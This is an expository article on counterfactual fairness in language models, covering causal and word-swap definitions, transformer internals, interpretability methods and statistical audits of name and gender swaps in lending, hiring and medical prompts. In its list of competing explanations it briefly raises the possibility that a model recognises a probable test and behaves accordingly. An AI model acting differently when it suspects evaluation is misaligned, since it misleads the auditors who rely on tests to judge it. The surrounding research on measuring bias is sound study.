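# Mechanistic explanations for counterfactual fairness in language models

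## What is being explained, and the parts of a language model involved

Researchers call a language model counterfactually fair if its answer stays the same when only a person's gender, race, culture or other protected attribute changes. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic that should not affect the decision. The subject comes up wherever a model helps make decisions about people, for instance in lending, hiring or insurance. It covers both whether the answers stay the same and what happens inside the model when they do.

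In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B-IT, an openly available Google model, 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair listed the same credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name common among Black Americans and the other a name common among White Americans. The prompt told the model to act as an expert mortgage underwriter and answer with one letter, A for approve or B for deny. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its answer differed in 22 pairs, a flip rate (the share of pairs in which the categorical answer changes) of about 1.5%.

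Two prompts like these, which differ only in how they express a protected attribute, form a counterfactual pair. If the model answers both the same way, several quite different internal processes could have produced that behaviour. The model might hardly use the name, or the name might push it towards denial while something else pushes it equally towards approval. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude from the matching approvals that Gemma does not use demographic information in its credit decisions, but the approvals support only the weaker claim that the name had almost no net effect on these prompts. Their own measurements inside the model found systematic differences between the two sets of names.

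A model does not always give the same output when a cue to a protected attribute changes. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit based on real mortgage applications, compared matched versions of each application, one set in a minority neighbourhood and the other in a White one. Among 1,690 Californian pairs in the audit's Hispanic group, Llama-3.1-8B denied 64.9% of the minority versions and 56.2% of the White ones, while Mistral-7B denied 38.8% and 38.5%. Yet Tripathy and Buckmann found parity in the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B when only the name changed. A neighbourhood is a proxy, a feature from which one can infer a protected attribute, and a model's decisions may stay the same when one cue changes but not when another does. Any claim of counterfactual fairness therefore needs to specify the model, the task and the cue.

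### From a causal definition to a word swap

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, defined the idea for statistical predictors such as those that price insurance. They start from a causal model, which consists of observed variables, background factors that no observed variable causes, and equations that compute each observed variable from its causes. A predictor $\hat{Y}$ is counterfactually fair if

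$$P(\hat{Y}_{a}(U) = y \mid x, a) = P(\hat{Y}_{a'}(U) = y \mid x, a)$$

for every outcome $y$ and every other value $a'$ that the attribute can take. Here $A$ is the protected attribute and $a$ the person's actual value of it. $X$ covers the other recorded facts about the person, with actual values $x$, and $U$ covers the background factors that nobody has recorded. The subscript $a'$ on $\hat{Y}$ means that one sets the attribute to $a'$ by hand and lets the equations run again. The same facts stand to the right of the bar on both sides, so the formula compares one person's prediction in the actual world with that same person's prediction in a world where they had belonged to another group.

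The example of an insurer predicting accidents shows how strict this definition is. Aggressive driving ($U$) causes accidents and also a taste for red cars ($X$). People of a certain race also tend to like red cars, but they drive no worse than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars fails the definition even if it never looks at race, because a driver of that race would have been less likely to own a red car and pay the higher price if they had been of another race.

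Text does not come with a set of causal equations. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, swapped words instead. They studied classifiers that rate how toxic an internet comment is, and a baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic against 2% for "Some people are straight". Their criterion, counterfactual token fairness, requires

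$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } x \in X,\ x' \in \Phi_{\mathcal{A}}(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for text $x$, $X$ is now the set of texts, $\mathcal{A}$ is a list of identity words, $\Phi_{\mathcal{A}}(x)$ is the set of copies that result from exchanging one identity word for another, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference one will tolerate. Averaging $|f(x) - f(x')|$ over the copies gives a gap for each text, and averaging again gives a gap for a whole dataset.

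In Kusner's version, changing a driver's race also changes whatever race had caused, perhaps including the choice of car, whereas a word swap leaves the car red. The two criteria can therefore disagree in both directions. As a made-up example, let the liking for red cars be $X = U + A$, with $A$ equal to 0 or 1, and let the true accident risk be $U$.

- A program that predicts $\hat{Y} = X$ passes the word swap, since it never reads $A$. It fails Kusner's definition, since moving $A$ from 0 to 1 raises $X$, and the prediction with it, by 1.
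- A program that predicts $\hat{Y} = X - A$ recovers $U$ exactly and satisfies Kusner's definition. It fails the word swap, because changing $A$ while $X$ stays fixed moves the prediction by 1.

The second program is less odd than it looks. Kusner and colleagues point out that in a linear version of their example, ordinary regression on both race and car colour amounts to regression on $U$.

A swap tests how the model responds to a cue in the prompt, not the person's whole causal history, so a model that passes may still rely on colleges, postcodes or job gaps that the attribute helped to cause. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion is narrower than the general one, but they see an advantage in it because exchanging a word is well defined, whereas social scientists dispute whether anyone can meaningfully "change" a person's race.

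A single-word swap can go wrong even as a test of cues. In *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification*, Lohia (2022) gives the example of a sentence about a statue of Christ in a church. Swapping one word produces a statue of Vishnu in a church or a statue of Christ in a temple. The new sentence mixes cues and reads strangely, so a changed score might reflect the strangeness. Lohia instead replaces all the connected words together.

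Language models raise a further difficulty, because they write free text. Two good answers may share hardly a sentence. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, handle this by splitting a prompt into content $C$ that does not mention the attribute and a template $T$ that inserts it. That gives the pair $x = T(C, a)$ and $x' = T(C, a')$, and they require

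$$p_\theta(h \mid x) \approx p_\theta(h \mid x')$$

for every behaviour $h$. Here $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model's current parameters, and $h$ is the result of applying a function $H$ to the model's response. $H$ extracts what matters for the task, such as the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone. A different pronoun is harmless and a different recommendation is not. This condition, the same task-relevant behaviour on both prompts, goes by the name of counterfactual invariance, and it is what the mechanisms have to explain. Demir and colleagues concede that $H$ has no general form for open-ended text. Anyone who applies the condition also has to decide how close is close enough, for which a common yardstick is the paraphrase baseline, the change in output that a harmless rewording causes.

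### Matching pairs and equal rates

Counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity, which requires a predictor to give each outcome equally often in each group, or $P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} \mid A = 1)$. In its 22 discordant pairs, Gemma approved twelve mortgage applicants only under the White-associated name and ten only under the Black-associated name. The approval rates therefore differ by only two approvals in 1,500, although changing the name changed the decision for all 22 applicants. The rates would be equal even if 200 decisions had flipped in each direction.

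Conversely, a model that ignores names will approve two groups at different rates if their incomes differ, because the applications then differ in more than the name.

Researchers have disagreed about whether counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are equivalent in theory. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any algorithm satisfying counterfactual fairness also satisfies demographic parity, and that a trivial modification makes any algorithm with demographic parity counterfactually fair. Silva (2024), who co-wrote the original definition of counterfactual fairness, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that neither claim holds in general. Silva accepts that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest causal set-up, where the predictor depends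 only on background factors unrelated to the protected attribute.

In the counterexample, each person's score is how far they stand above or below their own group's average, in units of that group's spread. Both groups then have identical score distributions, so parity holds. But a person who is one unit above average in one group might not have been one unit above average in the other. That depends on how a person's actual result correlates with the result they would have had in the other group, which no data can settle because each person's result is observed in only one group. Silva's argument looks right. For language models, it means that equal approval rates cannot replace a pair-by-pair comparison.

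### How a name could reach the answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for translation. The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. The vector that the model holds for a token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe an update that amounts, with minor terms left out, to

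$$h_\ell(i) = h_{\ell-1}(i) + a_\ell(i) + m_\ell(i)$$

where $h_\ell(i)$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. Each layer keeps the old state and adds two things to it, a contribution $a_\ell(i)$ from attention and a contribution $m_\ell(i)$ from a multilayer perceptron.

Attention lets one token take in information from others. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes

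$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head derives three vectors from every token's hidden state. A query (a row of $Q$) represents the kind of information relevant to updating the token, a key (a row of $K$) represents what the token can be matched on, and a value (a row of $V$) is the information that the head will copy from it. The head takes the dot product of the updating token's query with the key of each token it can read, which gives one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, to keep them from growing too large. The softmax function then turns the scores into attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results.

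A name's contribution through an attention head depends on both its attention weight and its value vector, which is one reason researchers disagree about how much they can conclude from a low weight.

The multilayer perceptron works on each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix of learned numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. This can add associations to a token that aren't in the prompt. Geva and colleagues found that in two older models, the perceptrons in the early layers added most of these associations to the subject of a sentence. A first name plausibly picks up its racial or gender associations in the same way, but this is a guess, since their experiments concerned facts such as who owns a company.

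After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Tripathy and Buckmann blocked every token except A, which means approval, and B. The decision is the letter with the higher logit, and the margin $\text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B$ measures how strongly the output favors approval. A name can change the margin considerably without changing the decision.

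Their template puts the applicant's name first and the credit details after it. In models of this type, a token has access only to itself and earlier tokens, so information can flow from the name to the income or county tokens but not back. The final token, where the answer forms, can receive information from the name directly or through a token in between, such as the credit score. Since only attention moves information between tokens, any effect of the name on the answer has to pass through at least one attention link.

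### Four ways to look inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from hidden states. A linear probe predicts $\hat{y} = g(W h_\ell + b)$, where $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted in training, and $g$ converts the result into a prediction. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the hidden state, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that the model may not use it in any later computation.

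Activation patching replaces an internal activation from one run of a model with the corresponding activation from another. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe running the model on one prompt and saving its activations, then running it on a second prompt while overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and checking how the output changes. If the patch restores a behaviour, the activation was sufficient to restore it in that setting, and if the patch breaks a behaviour, the activation was necessary to maintain it.

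Patching is hard to apply to counterfactual invariance because it normally traces how a difference between prompts leads to a difference in output, and an invariant pair has no difference in output. It can still reveal effects that cancel out. Suppose one name lowers the margin by 2 through one head and raises it by 2 through another. Patching both heads leaves the margin unchanged, but patching only one changes it by 2. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves, for simplified cases, that patches at one site can still miss some interactions between sites.

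Steering adds a chosen direction to the hidden states during a run, or removes it. Tripathy and Buckmann took the average difference $\mu^\ell$ between the hidden states for Black-associated and White-associated names at layer $\ell$ and computed

$$\tilde{h}^\ell = h^\ell + d \cdot \alpha \cdot \mu^\ell$$

with $d = +1$ to push towards the Black-associated average, $d = -1$ to push the other way, and a strength $\alpha$ of up to 40. If decisions change, the direction is able to affect them, at least at that strength.

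Attention knockout blocks chosen attention links, so that information cannot pass directly from one token to another. Geva and colleagues set a link's score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly zero. Information can still pass indirectly through other tokens.

In *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, Floro and Benedetto (2026) ran a knockout with two controls. They used prompts about, for example, whom a festival should choose to speak on Feng Shui: a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, or either. In two or three attention heads per model, they cut the links that carry information from the cultural item to the words for the culturally related identity. Across eight models, this reduced the related identity's influence on the answer by 9 to 23%. Cutting the same links for the unrelated identity did not reduce this influence in the four instruction-tuned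 models, and cutting links in randomly chosen heads had an average effect close to zero. The controls make it less likely that the drop came only from general damage to the network.

### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a mechanistic explanation as one that concerns the neural network itself, refers to real entities inside it, gives a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, and can be refuted. "The developers trained it to be fair" may be true of a model, but it doesn't meet these criteria because it names no part of the model and traces no path from the name to the letter. A mechanistic explanation of counterfactual invariance has to name the heads, layers or directions involved, follow the attribute from its tokens to the point where its influence ends, and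 predict what an intervention along the way will do. For example, an explanation that layer 30 cancels the effect of the name should predict that disabling the cancellation makes the two answers diverge.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that matches its internal steps. The distinction matters here because all the rival accounts of an invariant pair yield the same letter for both members, so they reproduce the outputs equally well.

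A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, fits their definition less neatly. They class reading it as an explanation of the wider system, but the written tokens go back into the network as input, and attention heads process them like any other tokens. Researchers can therefore edit the reasoning and test whether the answer changes accordingly.

Five explanations compete, and more than one may hold at once, even within a single model:

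- The model pays little attention to the attribute, so its heads copy too little from the relevant tokens to affect the answer.
- The model encodes the attribute, but later computation keeps it from changing the output, which is known as suppression.
- The model fails to recognise the attribute, because the name or other cue does not call up the group that the researchers had in mind.
- The two prompts initially pull the model towards different answers, and the reasoning that it writes out brings them back together.
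- The test was too weak to show a difference, whether because the cases were too easy, the measure was too coarse, or the model recognised a probable test and behaved accordingly.

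## How invariance is measured and what a null result shows

Before asking why a model's answers stay the same, researchers need to establish that they do, and the result can depend on what they measure. The simplest measure is the flip rate. For $N$ counterfactual pairs it is

$$\text{FR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}(x_i')\right]$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's categorical answer to prompt $x$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they match. The flip rate is easy to understand and works with any model, including those that return only text. Its weakness is that it ignores everything except which answer came out on top.

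*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) gives the example of a model whose probability of answering yes falls from 0.95 to 0.85 after a swap. Both probabilities are above 0.5, so the answer stays yes and no flip is counted. But the probability of a no has tripled, from 0.05 to 0.15. If a lender's software drew each answer at random according to these probabilities, the model would turn down ten more applicants in every hundred. A shift from 0.51 to 0.49 is a fifth of the size but counts as a flip.

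Measures that use the probabilities avoid this problem. One is the difference in log-odds,

$$\Delta_i = \ln\frac{p(x_i')}{1-p(x_i')} - \ln\frac{p(x_i)}{1-p(x_i)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of a yes. If the model can only answer A or B, the log-odds of A are just the margin $\text{logit}_A - \text{logit}_B$, so this is the change in the margin.

Questions with more than two possible answers need a measure that covers the whole list. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is

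$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log_2 \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

where $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ are the probabilities of answer $k$ on the two prompts. It is zero if they agree on every answer and has no upper limit. It also depends on which prompt comes first. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) removes both inconveniences by comparing each set of probabilities with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

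$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

With logarithms to base 2, this is always between 0 and 1. For the two shifts above, the measures come out as follows:

| Probability of a yes | Flip? | Change in log-odds | KL | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 to 0.85 | No | −1.21 | 0.073 | 0.021 |
| 0.51 to 0.49 | Yes | −0.08 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

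Neither divergence has a sign. They register that the answer moved but not whom the move favoured. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression,

$$\Delta_i = \beta\, d_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\Delta_i$ is again a change in log-odds, $d_i$ is $+1$ if the swap made the person female and $-1$ if it made the person male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the swap's direction doesn't explain. Suppose that every swap to female lowers the log-odds by 0.5 and every swap to male raises them by 0.5. The plain average of the changes is then zero, but $\beta$ is $-0.5$.

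All of these measures except the flip rate require access to the model's probabilities, which the makers of some commercial models don't provide.

### How much any rewording changes the answer

A high flip rate does not show that the attribute made the difference. Yang and colleagues argue that every swap is what epidemiologists call a compound treatment. A swap that changes a patient's gender also changes which words are in the prompt, how common they are and how they fit the rest of the sentence. One researcher might change the gender by replacing "male" with "female" in the patient's record, and another by changing only the pronouns. The model may respond differently to the two texts, so "the effect of gender on the answer" has no single value.

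They demonstrated the problem on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about patients. After removing the questions where gender matters clinically, they had 919 left. Swapping the gender terms changed 14.9% of the answers from an 8-billion-parameter version of the DeepSeek-R1 model, but paraphrasing a single sentence without changing the gender changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone does not show a serious gender bias. The difference is about seven answers, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 27% of the time if gender swaps had no more effect than paraphrases. For a 70-billion-parameter version, gender swaps changed 7.4% of the answers and paraphrases changed 6.0%. That difference is also small, but chance would produce one at least as large only about 4% of the time.

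The comparison is fair only if the paraphrase is about as large an edit as the swap. When Yang and colleagues reworded medical questions more and more heavily, from 5% of the tokens to 60%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. They therefore matched the two edits case by case:

1. Count the share of tokens that the swap changes in this prompt.
2. Have another model (GPT-5.2) paraphrase the original prompt, keeping the meaning and changing the same share of tokens.
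3. Measure the share actually changed and try again if it is off by more than half a percentage point, up to 50 times.
4. If no attempt is close enough, take the closest one that changes fewer tokens than the swap.

For example, one gender swap changed 1 of 58 tokens, and its matched paraphrase changed a "somewhat intense" ache to a "fairly intense" one.

Each original prompt $x_i$ now has a swapped version $x_i'$ and a paraphrased version $x_i''$. With $D$ standing for JSD or KL, the test uses the difference

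$$\delta_i = D(x_i, x_i') - D(x_i, x_i'')$$

and checks whether its average is above zero by more than chance would explain. Taking the difference within each prompt matters because some cases are close calls in which any edit changes the answer. These cases raise both terms and largely cancel out. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues instead redrew the set of cases at random, with repeats, 1,000 times and looked at how often the swap's flip rate exceeded the paraphrase's.

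They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a benchmark whose creators had reported that changes of gender and writing style affect models' medical advice more than human experts' advice. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient can manage at home. Four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two Llama models make 120 tests. The two extra measures, mutual information and the phi coefficient, summarise how well the yes-or-no answers agree across versions, so they miss the same shifts that the flip rate misses. Only 5 tests were significant after correcting for the number of tests. All five concerned the smaller model's response to more colourful language, and none concerned gender.

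Such results depend heavily on the choice of comparison. On the question about managing at home, colourful language flipped the larger model's answers 10 percentage points more often than an irrelevant sentence at the start of the prompt did, but only 2 points more often than a matched paraphrase did.

This kind of test found a bias in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, so it is not too strict to detect anything. Yang and colleagues had two Qwen3 models decide whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse. For the 32-billion-parameter model, making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.49, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6, but swaps flipped its answers only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrases did. The log-odds varied across biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so very few were close enough to zero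 for a shift of half a unit to change the answer. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the excess flip rate of the 8-billion-parameter model was no longer significant, so counting flips alone would have suggested that the model was invariant, but the regression still found a shift of about the same size.

The paraphrase baseline can also hide a bias if researchers compare only the size of the changes. Suppose, for example, that every swap to female lowers the log-odds of a favourable answer by 0.5, while paraphrases move them by 0.5 up or down at random. The average divergences will be about equal and the paired test will show no difference, even though every swap disadvantages women. This calls for caution about another of the paper's results. On DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a favourable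 answer from the larger Llama model by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic contrasts exceeded the paraphrase baseline. But none of the five measures in that comparison measures direction, and random sensitivity to wording is not the most natural explanation for an average shift of a whole unit one way.

Yang and colleagues interpret their null results as showing that the effect of a swap is indistinguishable from that of a paraphrase, not that the swap has no effect. They also point out that their medical datasets are small, and that a paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the baseline too high.

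### When no difference appears

A test may find no significant difference because the model is invariant or because there were too few cases to detect an effect. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a search for biases that models don't mention, reports power for paired yes-or-no decisions. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and a strict correction for multiple tests, an effect had to be about 4 to 5 percentage points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The 52 biases the search found averaged 3.4 points, so it probably missed others of that size.

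Gemma's 22 split decisions in the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann make a convenient example. Let $b = 12$ be the approvals only under the White-associated name, $c = 10$ those only under the Black-associated name, and $n = 1{,}500$ the number of pairs. The gap in approval rates and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary from one sample to the next, are

$$\hat{g} = \frac{b - c}{n} = 0.13 \text{ points}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = 0.31 \text{ points}$$

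Pairs where both answers agree drop out of the numerator of the first formula, which is why a paired test can be precise. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −0.5 to +0.75 points. Zero is well inside it, so the data are compatible with no gap. They are also compatible with a half-point gap in favour of White-associated names, which would come to 5,000 approvals over a million applications. A gap of a full point is outside the interval.

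The interval is probably a little too narrow, because the formula treats the 1,500 pairs as independent even though they share only 15 names per group. It also describes only the gap between the groups. Finding out whether the 22 flips had anything to do with race would require a paraphrase baseline.

Equivalence testing turns this reasoning into a formal procedure. An ordinary test starts from the assumption that there is no effect and looks for evidence against it. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as some margin $m$, in one direction or the other, and the data have to rule that out. The usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), requires both

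$$\frac{\hat{g} + m}{\text{SE}} > 1.645 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\hat{g} - m}{\text{SE}} < -1.645$$

at the 5% level. The first condition rules out a gap of $-m$ or below and the second a gap of $+m$ or above. As *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) explains, running two tests here needs no extra correction, since both have to succeed and the chance of two false alarms together can't exceed the chance of one.

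With a margin of one point, the two ratios for the mortgage data are 3.6 and −2.8, so the gap is equivalent to zero within that margin. With a margin of half a point, the ratios are 2.0 and −1.2, and the second condition fails. If the true gap were zero and pairs kept flipping at the same rate, a study would need about 5,000 pairs for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within half a point.

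The result then depends on the margin, which researchers have chosen in different ways. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in models that grade answers, fixed its margin in advance at 0.30 points on a five-point rating scale. *Relative Bias* (2025) set its margin at a multiple of the spread among a group of comparison models. This is useful when nobody knows what size of difference matters, but the more the comparison models disagree with one another, the larger the bias that passes as negligible. For a decision such as a loan, it seems better to base the margin on the harm a gap would cause and set it at the largest gap one would tolerate.

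Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took their equivalence margins from effects reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. They gave five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients in which only the name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. On a five-point rating of job applicants, Black-associated names scored 0.047 points higher than White-associated ones, with an uncorrected 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This advantage may well be real, since the interval just excludes zero, but the equivalence test excluded one as large as the earlier study's 0.090, so it counts as equivalent to zero within that margin.

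Vohra and Ravikiran got null results when the models ranked job applicants, loan applicants and emergency patients side by side. For job applicants, they could exclude a penalty of 0.067 rank positions, the size found in the earlier study, but only after adding 12,000 more places in the rankings. For loan applicants and emergency patients, they could exclude only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions respectively, so a penalty of the earlier size remains possible.

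Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 24 configurations of 17 models on descriptions of patients in pain. None of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. Every difference between patients in the models' pain ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10, was equivalent to zero within one point. But a smaller study of four models in the same paper could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in the decision to give a strong opioid. Young and Matthews therefore describe the opioid results as no detected difference, not as proof of no difference.

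### Checking that the test can find something

A positive control is a change that ought to alter the result. If it doesn't, a null result from the same test means little. As a positive control, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked the models whether the patient was male. The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger, so both models could read the gender terms and the analysis could detect the change. As a negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older, which had almost no effect. A test that passes these checks may still miss a much smaller effect, such as a flip rate of 2%.

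Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to a model's rankings of emergency patients to test how large a disparity their analysis could detect. The analysis estimated an added disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval around the smaller estimate, −0.07 to 0.22, included zero. It reliably detected added disparities of 0.25 and above. The disparities that researchers disagree about are smaller, and equivalence tests provide better evidence about those. Adding artificial disparities also tests only the statistical analysis, because the researchers add them after the model has answered.

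Neither of these controls would catch a model that gives everyone the same answer. A model that denies every mortgage has a flip rate of zero for race, gender and every other attribute, including income and credit score. Its gap and standard error are also zero, so the equivalence test succeeds at any margin. Ruling this out requires changing an input that should matter, such as the credit score, and checking that the decisions change accordingly.

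Something close to this happened in an earlier audit, *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which had five models assign emergency patients one of five levels of urgency, using 9,346 pairs of records that differed in the patient's gender and first name. When the prompt told Gemini-3-Flash to reason step by step, it put 93% of the patients in the most urgent category. Its agreement with human triage, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.598 to 0.006. The flip rate stayed just under 12%, but this doesn't show that the reasoning left the model's fairness intact, because with 93% of the answers identical, at most about 14% of the pairs could have flipped.

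In less extreme cases, the model answers nearly every question the same way because the questions are easy. For one of the three MedPerturb questions, the smaller Llama model answered yes for 99 of the 100 patients. When Yang and colleagues simulated effects of known size on that question, mutual information and the phi coefficient didn't detect even the largest, but JSD and KL did.

### Different cues, different results

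A null result also depends on how the prompt conveys the attribute. In the triage audit, the main swap changed both the gender terms and the name. To separate these, Young and Matthews ran one version that changed only the gender terms, so that Keisha became male, and another that changed only the name, so that Keisha became Aaliyah. The second version changes neither gender nor race, so it is a harmless edit, much like a paraphrase. Alongside the flip rate, they calculated the ratio of flips that rated the female patient less urgent to flips that rated the male patient less urgent. Because the name-only version keeps gender the same, its ratio shows only whether more flips went in one direction than the other.

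| Change | Gemini-3-Flash: flips | Gemini-3-Flash: ratio | DeepSeek-V3.1: flips | DeepSeek-V3.1: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |

On DeepSeek, changing gender terms alone was enough to put women at a disadvantage, but changing names alone was not. On Gemini, the disadvantage appeared only when both changed. Young and Matthews infer that opposite mechanisms produce the same bias in the two models, with Gemini responding to the patient's name and gender terms in combination.

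The inference is shaky for Gemini, where changing two things oddly flipped fewer answers than changing either one alone. Young and Matthews ran the main Gemini experiment through one cloud service and the separate swaps through another, then compared the separate swaps with the original answers, so differences between the services could have added flips. A third Gemini run on the second service, which removed the name and gender altogether, also flipped 18.0%, and it would be a coincidence for three such different edits to have nearly the same effect. DeepSeek ran on a single service throughout, so its figures are easier to interpret.

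A model's noise floor is how often it changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. Young and Matthews measured this directly only for Gemini on the second service, by submitting 500 records twice. The answers differed in two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%). Young and Matthews treat the flip rates of all five models, from 9.9% to 43.8%, as sensitivity to gender well beyond chance.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on this. In what they call the blind condition, they removed the patient's name, age and gender and replaced the pronouns with "they". The two records in each pair had differed only in name and gender, so this should have made them identical. Gemini's flip rate fell to 0.5%, but DeepSeek still gave different answers for 11.9% of the pairs, compared with 12.0% with the gender swap. This suggests that DeepSeek's noise floor on that service was around 12%, and that its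 flip rate provided almost no information about the effect of gender.

DeepSeek's bias shows up in the direction of the flips. The flips split evenly between the two members of a pair when the records were identical, but with the gender swap they went against the woman 2.15 times as often as against the man, a net difference of about 4.4% of all pairs. A researcher who subtracted the noise floor from the flip rate would have wrongly concluded that DeepSeek was invariant to gender.

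Noise of this size is not unusual. In their later pain audit, Young and Matthews cite Bellibatlu and colleagues, who found that a clinical AI agent given the same prompt again changed its action in 8.7% of cases, and in 17.9% when the decision concerned controlled drugs.

Some cues mislead because people rarely write that way in ordinary text. Many bias tests use templates with a slot for a group label, such as "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons". In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) filled three sets of templates with six racial labels and had a range of older and smaller open models classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. For each group, they computed the share of positive or neutral sentences that a model wrongly called negative, then subtracted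 the average over all groups. Many of the models made this mistake more often than average for sentences labeled "White", sometimes about as often as for those labeled "African American".

Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest that the cause is markedness rather than prejudice against White people. Markedness is the habit of naming a characteristic only when it departs from what writers assume. American texts tend to mention that a president is Black but not that a president is White, so "White president" is an unusual phrase, and models may handle unusual phrases worse. Similar irregularities appeared for default groups in gender and sexuality. The explanation is still a conjecture, because a proper test would require training a model from scratch on text that labels every group equally often.

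If they are right, templates can produce a false null as well as a false alarm. A model might treat a text less favourably because it mentions a Black person, and treat the matching text less favourably because "White" is an odd thing to write. The two penalties could cancel out, making the model look invariant. Kohankhaki and colleagues propose comparing labelled with unlabelled text, such as "a White CEO" with "a CEO", or using datasets in which people describe their own group membership rather than being identified by a word in the text. They note that studies using such self-descriptions do not show the strange pattern.

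Names avoid the odd phrasing but carry associations with social class and foreignness, and a model may not connect them with the intended group. Young and Matthews describe an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed the models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped. The size and even the direction of the apparent bias depended on the cue.

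### Answers in free text

It is clear when two yes-or-no decisions differ, but free-text answers differ in wording anyway, so researchers have to decide which differences matter. They may count certain kinds of words or compare the scores that another model gives to the two texts, but each method misses some differences.

*Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B on 30 requests for career advice, with eight descriptions of the person asking. Neither model ever refused, so refusal rates did not differ between the descriptions. The paper also counted hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps". GPT-4 used 0.73 per 100 words for younger US-born men and 0.40 for older US-born women (p = 0.012).

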